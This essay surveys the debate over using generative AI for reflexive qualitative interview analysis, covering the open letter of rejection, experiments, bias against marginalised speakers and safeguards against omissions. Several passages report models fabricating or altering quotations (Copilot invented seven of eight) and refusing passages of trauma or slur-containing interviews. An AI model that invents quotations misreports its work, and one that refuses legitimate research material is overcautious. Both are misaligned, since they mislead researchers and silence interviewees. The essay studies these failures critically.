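Researchers have to answer for the interview analyses they publish, and hundreds of them have decided that they should not use language models at all for one kind of analysis. They signed *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, an open letter by Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) with 419 signatories from 32 countries. Refusing keeps a model's errors out of the analysis, but it doesn't guarantee interviewees a fair reading or help people whose interviews nobody has time to read.

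The letter concerns reflexive analysis, in which researchers treat their own background and judgement as part of how they make sense of an interview. According to Akinselure (2025), in *Scholars reject AI in qualitative research*, the signatories give three grounds:

- Models only simulate intelligence and cannot make meaning.
- Qualitative research should remain a distinctly human practice.
- The technology does harm, especially to the environment and to workers in the Global South.

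These workers filter out toxic content, as Mirjam Glessmer explains on her blog about oceanography and teaching (*Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, 2026). The letter describes this objection as more ethical than methodological. It is the only one of the three that concerns people outside the interviews. A study meant to help one marginalised group could add to the burden on another. But the objection applies to almost any use of these models, so it can't explain why researchers should reject them for reflexive analysis in particular.

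### Why there is no neutral reading to automate

Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who co-wrote the letter, developed reflexive thematic analysis. In *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)*, Glessmer summarises a 2023 editorial in which Braun and Clarke distinguish two things that researchers call themes. A topic summary collects what people said about a subject, such as "good experiences in healthcare", and a researcher could write that heading before reading any interviews. A theme in their sense makes a point that unites the remarks, such as "validation of my personhood".

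The invented nurse's badge checks and failed applications could go under the topic "workplace difficulties". One analyst might develop the theme "having to prove that she belongs" and another "rules that apply only to some staff", and the transcript supports both.

Braun and Clarke reject the idea that coding can be accurate. They think meaning is not fixed in a transcript, and analysts create themes from the speaker's words and the analysts' own knowledge and assumptions. They want analysts to tell readers what those assumptions are. If they are right, a model cannot provide a neutral reading, and its reading does not come from a person who can explain their position, as an analyst's does.

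On this view, measuring whether two coders agree makes sense only if they ought to agree. A high agreement score would therefore not persuade Braun and Clarke that a model can do reflexive analysis, and a low score would not count against the model. But a transcript can still rule out some readings, such as the "hatred for white people" in one model's summary, even if there are several good ways to read the rest of that interview.

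Reflexive analysis gives interviewees only limited protection, because the analyst still controls the interpretation. Braun and Clarke suggest asking participants to check an analysis, but they see a tension in this, since it can imply that a person's experience has one truth for the researcher to get right. A white analyst who describes her background honestly can still misread a Black interviewee, whether or not she uses a model.

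### Can a model interpret an interview?

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, argues that the rejection of these models relies largely on normative and speculative claims. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a machine's answers could pass for a person's. De Paoli similarly asks whether a researcher and a model together can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. Answering this does not require knowing whether the model understands the interviews, and we can't directly observe other people's understanding either.

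De Paoli also repeated part of an earlier experiment, in which Jowsey and other researchers had given Microsoft's Copilot five sets of interviews that human researchers had already analysed. One set came from 21 practitioners and 12 parents with traits of borderline personality disorder. Copilot found eight themes, all about the parents. It made up seven of its eight quotations and altered the other.

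De Paoli blames the design, in which the researchers entered all the interviews at once and asked for every stage of the analysis in a single prompt. De Paoli instead had GPT-4o code one interview at a time, then merge the codes and group them into themes in separate steps. This produced eight themes for the parents and six for the practitioners. De Paoli traced a sample of 21 quotations and found all of them in the interviews, although four left out some words.

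The second result shows that Copilot's failure doesn't prove that models in general can't do this work. But some of the new themes lost important parts of the original analysis. For the parents' interviews, De Paoli matches the human researchers' theme "Unsupported parenting" to the model's "Support Systems and Community", which is about how access to support can relieve isolation. This loses the original point that parents lack support. The human researchers also had a theme about trauma, including the legacy of abuse. De Paoli found no match for it when the model analysed each group separately, but the model produced a theme about trauma when it analysed both groups together.

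De Paoli matched the themes mainly by their labels, so the underlying codes may have kept more of what the parents said. De Paoli also doubts that the system did a better job than the original researchers. But coming close to a human analyst is a weak standard for marginalised interviewees, because the analyst may have misread them too, and a good overall match can hide poor results for a few people.

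### Who has the final say?

In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) argue that rejecting the technology entirely would hold back new methods and isolate qualitative research. They compare models to the software researchers already use to organise their codes, and argue that a model can be a legitimate aid to reflexive research if researchers use it critically and stay in close control.

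Nguyen-Trung and Friese make a fuller case in the paper that Glessmer summarises. People code interviews because they can't hold all the material in memory at once. Models work differently, so making them imitate human coding produces something that only looks like analysis. Nguyen-Trung and Friese would rather researchers questioned the model about the interviews. The model would supply passages, summaries and contrasts, and the researcher would decide what they mean, check them against the interviews and look for cases that don't fit.

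How well this protects interviewees depends on what researchers ask the model first. Causal Map's *GenAI is distracted by shiny things* (2025), which also supports using AI in qualitative research, objects that asking for the main themes leaves the model to make many judgements about what matters, and to whom. If the model's first list leaves out racism, a researcher may never ask about it. Glessmer would accept using a model to find a half-remembered quotation, but worries that researchers under time pressure will trust plausible summaries.

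Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the signatories' concerns about meaning, reflexivity, bias and the environment, but does not think they justify rejecting every use. Greenhalgh wants the debate to focus on epistemic authority, or who decides what the material means, and distinguishes AI-led from human-led analysis. Analysis would be human-led if, for example, a researcher had a model find every mention of the police in 100 interviews and then read those passages herself. Asking the model for themes, then looking for quotations to illustrate them, would be closer to AI-led.

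This distinction is more useful than a yes-or-no rule because it identifies the uses most likely to replace the speaker's framing with a model's. But a researcher who formally has the final say can still accept whatever the model suggests. The distinction also divides authority between the researcher and the model and gives the interviewee none.

In *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* (2026), Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer argue that "generative AI" covers many models, some of which researchers can run and adjust themselves, so it is not a single method to accept or reject. They see it as continuing a longer tradition of analysing text by computer. They suggest using models to propose alternative readings and find cases that contradict a theme. They also ask for "technological reflexivity", which includes recording prompts, watching for a model's biases and keeping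 control of the interpretation.

For someone who could be deported, it matters whether their words stay on a university's machine or go to a company. Running a model locally protects their privacy, but the model can still misrepresent what they said. The life-story and firearm studies both used freely available models on secure machines, and those models still distorted or refused parts of people's accounts. The variety of models also doesn't answer the letter's first objection, because the signatories think no model can make meaning.

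Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, also oppose using these models but rely more on practical reasons. Companies don't reveal how their models work, and researchers have no shared standards for documenting or checking the output. Someone has to search the interviews again to find what a model missed, which uses up much of the time saved. This is a serious problem for marginalised speakers because a model can distort their accounts by leaving things out. Quick, reliable checking would weaken this objection, but not the claim about meaning.

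### What working researchers fear

Some researchers neither fully adopt these models nor refuse them. Schroeder and colleagues interviewed 20 qualitative and mixed-method researchers in the summer of 2024. Sixteen were PhD students, and nearly all worked at North American universities. Fourteen were exploring the use of models to collect or analyse data, although many of the 20 had serious doubts.

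Nine worried that bias would make models unsuitable for studying people who are poorly represented in the training data, including people who don't speak English. One said that AI often wrongly identifies queer content as hateful. Another had found that ChatGPT gave reductive information about grieving women from different backgrounds. A third objected that interviewees "didn't agree to editing their words or modifying their perspective".

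Some of the researchers studied undocumented immigrants, political exiles or disabled people. These researchers felt strongly that nobody should put such people's data into the models readily available at the time, because revealing someone's identity could have grave consequences. Another researcher feared losing participants' trust if they found out that a model had processed their words.

One researcher used a model to find certain kinds of gender-based harassment among millions of Reddit comments, then analysed and interpreted the results by hand. No team could read that much material, so refusing to use any automated tool would have left most of the harassment unexamined.

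Schroeder and colleagues recorded researchers' opinions and experiences, but did not test whether the models misread these groups. The sample was small, and the tools have changed since 2024. They also did not interview the people whose accounts the models might misread.

### Does refusal leave more people unheard?

Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, argues that following the letter would leave the experiences of patients, workers and migrants invisible, because few teams can afford to analyse large collections by hand. Goh runs a company that sells AI for qualitative research and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

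Goh's main example is a study of 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's group discussions. A model agreed with expert analysts about the children's reasoning 96% of the time. Without AI, the analysis would have taken two assistants most of an academic year. In one case the model counted a child's personal story as evidence for an argument, and the researchers decided they had been wrong to dismiss the story.

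This is good evidence that a model can help with a large collection, and even correct its users, but much weaker evidence about migrants' accounts of abuse. The 96% figure doesn't show whether the errors mostly affected particular children, and Goh gives no example of interviews that went unread because researchers refused to use AI. As a reader commented under the article, the letter doesn't tell researchers to avoid AI in all qualitative research. A team could still use AI to sort 371 transcripts into agreed categories without going against the letter.

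An invented case shows when Goh's argument works. A team has 300 interviews with migrant workers and time to read 60. Six of the workers describe the same rare form of abuse by employers. If the team picks 60 interviews at random, it has a 26% chance of reading none of the six. Now suppose a model processes all 300 and has a 50% chance of missing each of the six accounts. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all six is about 1.6% (0.5⁶). Refusing to use the model would make the abuse much more likely to go unnoticed.

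But a model's misses may have a common cause. If all six workers quote a slur that makes the model refuse, it could miss every one of them, however many interviews it processes. It could also describe all six accounts as "workplace challenges". In earlier tests on interviews with refugees and their hosts in Bangladesh, models' errors varied with the interviewee's characteristics, so it would be unwise to assume that a model's misses are independent.

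Goh's claim is therefore most plausible when the collection is too large for people to read, the model's errors don't depend on who is speaking, and a person reads the passages the model finds.

### What could evidence settle?

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could compare how often models and human analysts misstate marginalised interviewees' accounts when both have the same deadline. To test whether critical use works, they could randomly assign analysts to see a model's themes either before or after reading the transcripts, then count how many accounts of racism or abuse each group noticed. They could also survey research teams to find out how many interviews go unread because the team rejects AI, and how many because the team lacks money or staff.

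The letter's second reason is harder to test because it depends on what qualitative research is for. An accurate analysis is useful for learning what happened to people and how often, whether or not the model understands anything. But if the purpose is for one person to understand another and take responsibility for that understanding, a model's analysis would fall short even if it matched a good researcher's word for word. De Paoli accepts that evidence is unlikely to reconcile such opposed philosophical positions.

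Marginalised people may not agree on this either. A migrant worker who wants the authorities to act on abuse may prefer a quick analysis of 300 accounts to a careful reading of 60, while another interviewee may care more about having a person listen. Researchers could ask interviewees what they prefer before the interview. This would give them a say in a debate that researchers have mostly held among themselves, though it wouldn't settle what qualitative research is for.

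## Which safeguards could protect the people described?

Researchers have tested a few safeguards for AI summaries, mostly on medical notes, but nobody appears to have tested whether any of them protects marginalised interviewees. The medical results are useful because they show roughly how many omissions people and software find. Many other measures, such as keeping the words a speaker uses to describe harm, are supported only by argument.

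### Testing the model first

The most direct check is to run a model on some of the study's own interviews and compare the summaries across groups. Subbiah and colleagues have released the code for their positionality portrait and propose that studies using a model to interpret people's accounts should publish one. Making a portrait requires little beyond computing time. But it compares averages, so it misses a serious error in one person's summary. It also needs more people than many interview studies have. In a group of 20, each person accounts for five percentage points, so only a large shift would stand out from chance.

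Companies that build or buy these systems may not find a ready-made public test they can use. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Emma Harvey and colleagues interviewed 12 people, most of them at technology companies, whose work included evaluating language-model systems for representational harms. All 12 had at some point decided against using a public test, and five had found none they could use.

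The practitioners' main complaint was that the tests did not measure what they were meant to measure. One practitioner examined a dataset for gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that many of the texts merely contained words for gender. The tests also didn't fit the practitioners' systems. A general list of racial stereotypes, for example, may have little to do with the errors a workplace assistant makes. Half the practitioners were uneasy about public test data because a model might have been trained on it. Practitioners could be unable to use even a sound test if a contract barred their company from sending customers' data to an outside tool, or if managers gave them no time to look for tests.

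Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers define the harm before building a test for it, explain what high and low scores mean, and make tests that others can adapt and run on their own machines. Their sample can't show how common the problems are. Their unsolicited emails to 73 people led to one interview, and people who had struggled with public tests may have been more willing to talk.

A portrait avoids several of these problems because it uses the study's own transcripts and can run on the researchers' own computers. But as one practitioner said, "you end up with a number", and the team must still decide when that number becomes a cause for concern. It should therefore set a threshold before it sees the results.

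An earlier version of the interview study, *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), mentions another obstacle. Some practitioners had colleagues who saw no point in measuring openly demeaning text because they thought models with safety training were so unlikely to produce it. A search for demeaning text would not flag a summary that leaves out a brother's death.

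### Making the gaps visible

Refusals are the easiest gaps to expose. Software can log every passage of every interview and record whether the model processed it, refused it or cut it short. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* counted refusals, so such a log is feasible. The log takes almost no work to keep, but a person then has to spend time reading the refused passages. It also can't show what a model left out of a passage it did process.

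These silent omissions are common in medical summaries. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested seven commercial note-writing tools on eight staged consultations and found that omissions were the most frequent type of error (*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*).

A second model is a poor check for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight checking methods on pairs of clinical notes, each with a flawed note and its correct version. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the methods scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the two apart when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing one, probably because a missing fact leaves no text for the checker to examine.

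It helps if the checker first lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note. Two versions of this method flagged 25% and 37% of the notes that had an omission, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the complete ones. Both versions failed when the note mentioned the missing fact in passing elsewhere. The method may also miss omissions in accounts of interviews, because a list of facts should include a brother's death but might not include the speaker's belief that racism explains what happened at work.

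*OmitEHR* (2026) gives reviewers a ranked list of possible omissions. Two doctors checked the top ten for each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries. In 24 of the 25, they agreed on at least one omission that mattered. For 44% of the suggestions, neither doctor found a meaningful omission, so reviewers would spend much of their time on false leads.

### Do human reviewers notice omissions?

Human reviewers miss many omissions, though perhaps no more often than they miss false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed notes with planted errors. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. If the same holds for interviews, a reviewer's approval is weak protection against either kind of error.

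Reviewers do better when they have the source beside the summary and are told to look for gaps. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians complete 75 reviews under these conditions. Without the CARE software, the clinicians found 50.4% of the important omissions. In the other reviews, the software highlighted source sentences that the summary seemed to have missed, and the clinicians and the software together found 79.0%. Reviews took about 11 minutes with or without the software.

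The 79% counts every omission that the software highlighted, even if the clinician ignored it. The share of omissions that clinicians marked themselves rose only to 60.3%, and this increase could be due to chance. On long records, the software had to highlight 62% to 72% of the source sentences to reach its target, so a reviewer would still have to read most of the record. An hour-long interview cut to a few sentences would probably cause the same problem.

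The software's guarantee has a more serious gap for marginalised speakers, because it limits the average share of omissions that go unhighlighted but not the share for any particular group. Suppose the limit is 15%, and half of the interviewees are Black and half are white. The software could leave 5% of the omissions unhighlighted for white interviewees and 25% for Black interviewees, and still meet its target. Anyone who used it on interviews would need to check each group separately. At the study's settings, the guarantee also requires at least 19 documents whose omissions are already known, which is nearly half of a 40-interview project.

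### Should the model ignore race?

Ignoring race can erase the reason a speaker gives for what happened, as in the invented nurse's account, but stating the speaker's race can introduce stereotypes, as it may have done in the life-story summaries.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, studied both risks with 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them, the right answer treats two groups differently. One such question asks which headgear a shop may refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. American law requires employers to accommodate religious dress within reason, so the answer is the cap. In the other half, the groups should get the same treatment. Two scores summarise the results:

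difference awareness = real differences the model identifies / all questions with a real difference

contextual awareness = real differences the model identifies / (real differences it identifies + false differences it adds)

Suppose there are 1,000 questions of each kind, and a model identifies 600 real differences and adds 200 false ones. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. If a new instruction raises the counts to 800 real differences and 500 false ones, difference awareness rises to 0.8 but contextual awareness falls to 800/1,300, or about 0.62.

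Wang and colleagues found this trade-off when they asked models to pay more attention to group differences. Telling models to be unbiased instead lowered difference awareness in nearly every test. The main exception was a set of questions about which religious groups had stronger grounds for asylum. In other tests, a model could correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation but, when told to be fair, answer that neither men nor women were.

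Ordinary fairness tests can miss the problem. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests and found that 32 rewarded models for treating groups alike. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on their new measures. Among the ten models they tested, all from 2024, the more capable ones were better at avoiding false differences between groups but no better at recognising real ones.

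Summarising an interview differs from choosing an answer because the speaker has often explained whether race mattered. A sensible compromise would be to leave the speaker's race out of the prompt but tell the model to keep any explanation the speaker gives, including racism. The summary of the invented nurse's account would then include race because she raised it. Nobody appears to have tested this instruction on interviews, and a model can still infer race from what a person says.

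### Keeping the speaker's words in view

Frankowska-Takhari makes four proposals for publishers that build AI into writing tools. A summary should not replace participants' own testimony. Tools should not automatically turn criticism into neutral administrative language, and they should make clear that a summary reduces the material. Authors should remain responsible for deciding which experiences matter. She has not tested these proposals, but developers could use them to design features for a summarisation tool.

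| Feature | What it could catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link from each statement to the transcript | Invented or exaggerated claims | Anything the summary leaves out | Time to open and read the passages |
| A verbatim quotation beside each statement | "Emotional strain" in place of "kicked out" | Important passages that nobody quotes | A higher risk of identifying the speaker |
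| A rule to keep the speaker's terms for harm | "Ableism" turned into "discrimination" | Harm that the speaker describes but does not name | Themes that are harder to compare across people |
| A label that marks the summary as a reduction | A reader's belief that the summary is complete | Every specific error | Almost nothing, but readers may ignore it |

Quotations need checking too. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), a software engineering study, a researcher chose quotations and checked them against the interviews. Claude then compared them with the transcripts again and found several that the paper had attributed to the wrong participant. An ordinary text search can check the wording without a model, but it would not have flagged the quotation from the Ugandan woman that stopped just before she spoke of killing herself. Each quotation should therefore link to the whole exchange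 around it.

Links would also spare asylum caseworkers the searching they complained about in the Home Office pilot. But caseworkers under pressure might not open them, and even unopened links could make a summary look more trustworthy.

### A reviewer who knows the dialect and setting

Someone who speaks African American English would know that "the guards be stopping me" describes something that keeps happening. Someone who knows the hospital might know whether other staff tell the same story. In the trauma study, researchers fluent in the dialect reviewed the transcripts, but no experiment seems to have tested whether such reviewers find more errors in AI summaries than other reviewers do. If a team has only one Black researcher, that person may end up checking every distressing account, and they can still misread a speaker whose life differs from their own.

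### Asking the people described

Most of the available evidence on member checking concerns transcripts rather than interpretations. Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009), in *Interviewee Transcript Review*, offered 51 senior figures in Canadian health care their transcripts and found that the changes added little to accuracy. In *The psychological process and support needs of HIV-positive individuals*, 12 of 15 participants changed nothing and three made small clarifications. Checking could still be useful for summaries, which, unlike transcripts, replace the person's words with someone else's.

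*Understanding changes and stability in the long-term use of technologies by seniors* describes a study in which researchers posted each participant a written summary soon after the interview. When one woman felt misinterpreted, they discussed it with her and took her objection into account in the analysis. Twenty-five of the 33 participants took part in a final check of the researchers' interpretations. Some of the others were ill or had died.

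Take-up can be much lower. Only seven of 31 women did the optional transcript check in *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression*. The protocol for *Exploring right ventricular function applicability in a prediction model*, a study of premature babies, rules out showing parents the analysis because it would arrive months later, take up time they could spend with their children and perhaps revive their distress. Reading a summary of their account might also revive distress for someone who had described childhood abuse.

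Agreement is also hard to interpret. *I Was Having My Midlife Fat Crisis*, a study of home exercise, notes the criticism that participants may not feel free to contradict a researcher. The questions researchers ask might affect this. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), researchers asked 12 participants whether each finding matched their experience and whether anything was inaccurate, overstated or missing. The answers did not change the researchers' interpretations. But four of the five interviewees in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* discussed its findings and contradicted some claims, and the team revised its analysis.

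A right to correct the record would go further than member checking, because the speaker would not depend on the researcher's goodwill. In the HIV study, participants could mark errors, add information or remove anything they wished, but two researchers accepted corrections only if they judged them to be clarifications rather than new information.

To use a right to correct summaries, asylum claimants would need translation, time and an understanding of which missing details mattered in law. Alsherif and Deen ask the government to suspend its asylum tools and provide remedies for affected applicants.

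Telling people that a model will read their words lets them refuse, but it doesn't correct the model's misreadings and might lead some people to say less. It also protects only the individual. Community control could address harm to the group, for example if an organisation of gun-violence survivors decided which models could process survivors' interviews and for what purpose. Alsherif and Deen want the government to consult civil society groups before any future use of AI in asylum decisions, but officials could ignore their advice, and the groups would have real control only if they could say no. Community control also raises the question of who speaks for the community, and it could silence a survivor who wants researchers to use their story. It seems that no one has trialled community control over AI summaries.

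### An illustration with 40 interviews

Suppose a team interviews 20 Black and 20 white patients about hospital care, for about an hour each. The steps in this invented study combine the safeguards above.

1. Before each interview, the team explains that a model on a university computer will summarise it and that a person will check the result. Anyone can choose a human analyst instead. All 40 accept the model.
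2. The team draws 12 transcripts at random, six from each group. Two readers, one of whom knows the dialect and the local hospitals, list what a fair summary of each would have to include. They do this before they see any summaries.
3. The model summarises these 12 interviews. The prompt does not mention race, but it tells the model to keep speakers' explanations and their own words for harm. The readers correct the summaries and count the missing items for each group. The team has agreed to reject the model if it misses more than a tenth of the items for either group.
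4. The model passes and summarises the other 28 interviews. A log lists every passage it refused, and a reader analyses those passages by hand.
5. Software links each statement to the transcript and checks the wording of quotations. For each of the 28, a reader goes through the whole transcript first and then corrects the summary.
6. The team offers all 40 people their own summaries, with the three questions about accuracy, exaggeration and omission.
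7. A named researcher signs each summary. The published paper includes the prompt, the number of refusals and the errors found in each group.

If reading a transcript and checking its summary takes an hour, the two readers need 24 hours for the first 12 interviews and one reader needs 28 hours for the rest. The refused passages add four hours, for a total of 56. At the rate of the human coders in the trauma study, analysing all 40 interviews by hand would take about 67 hours. The model saves 11 hours at most, and setting it up could easily take that long, so a team with 40 interviews might as well do the analysis itself.

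With 400 interviews, the team could save far more time, but mainly by skipping the full reading in step 5. The team would then depend on the sample, which is weak protection. Even in the 40-interview study, if four summaries had a serious error, the sample of 12 would have about a one in five chance of including none of them.

The full procedure would probably catch a false "hatred for white people", an invented quotation or a refused account of violence. Other failures could still get through:

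- The readers may miss omissions. The clinicians who had the source beside them and no software still missed about half, and nobody has tested whether reading the transcript first improves on that.
- A line that praises the invented nurse's resilience could survive if both readers thought it fair. She could object in step 6, but she might not reply. At the rates in the postpartum depression and ageing studies, between 9 and 30 of the 40 people would take part.
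- A mistake in the transcript would pass every check except perhaps the speaker's own, because the readers do not listen to the recording.
- A modest difference between the groups would be impossible to tell from chance with 20 people in each.
- An experience that only one person describes could be in that person's summary and still disappear when the team merges 40 summaries into themes. *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) has researchers check whether each theme a model proposes reflects a shared meaning or only a surface similarity. That would remove a bad theme, but it would not bring back the one patient whose experience fitted none of them.
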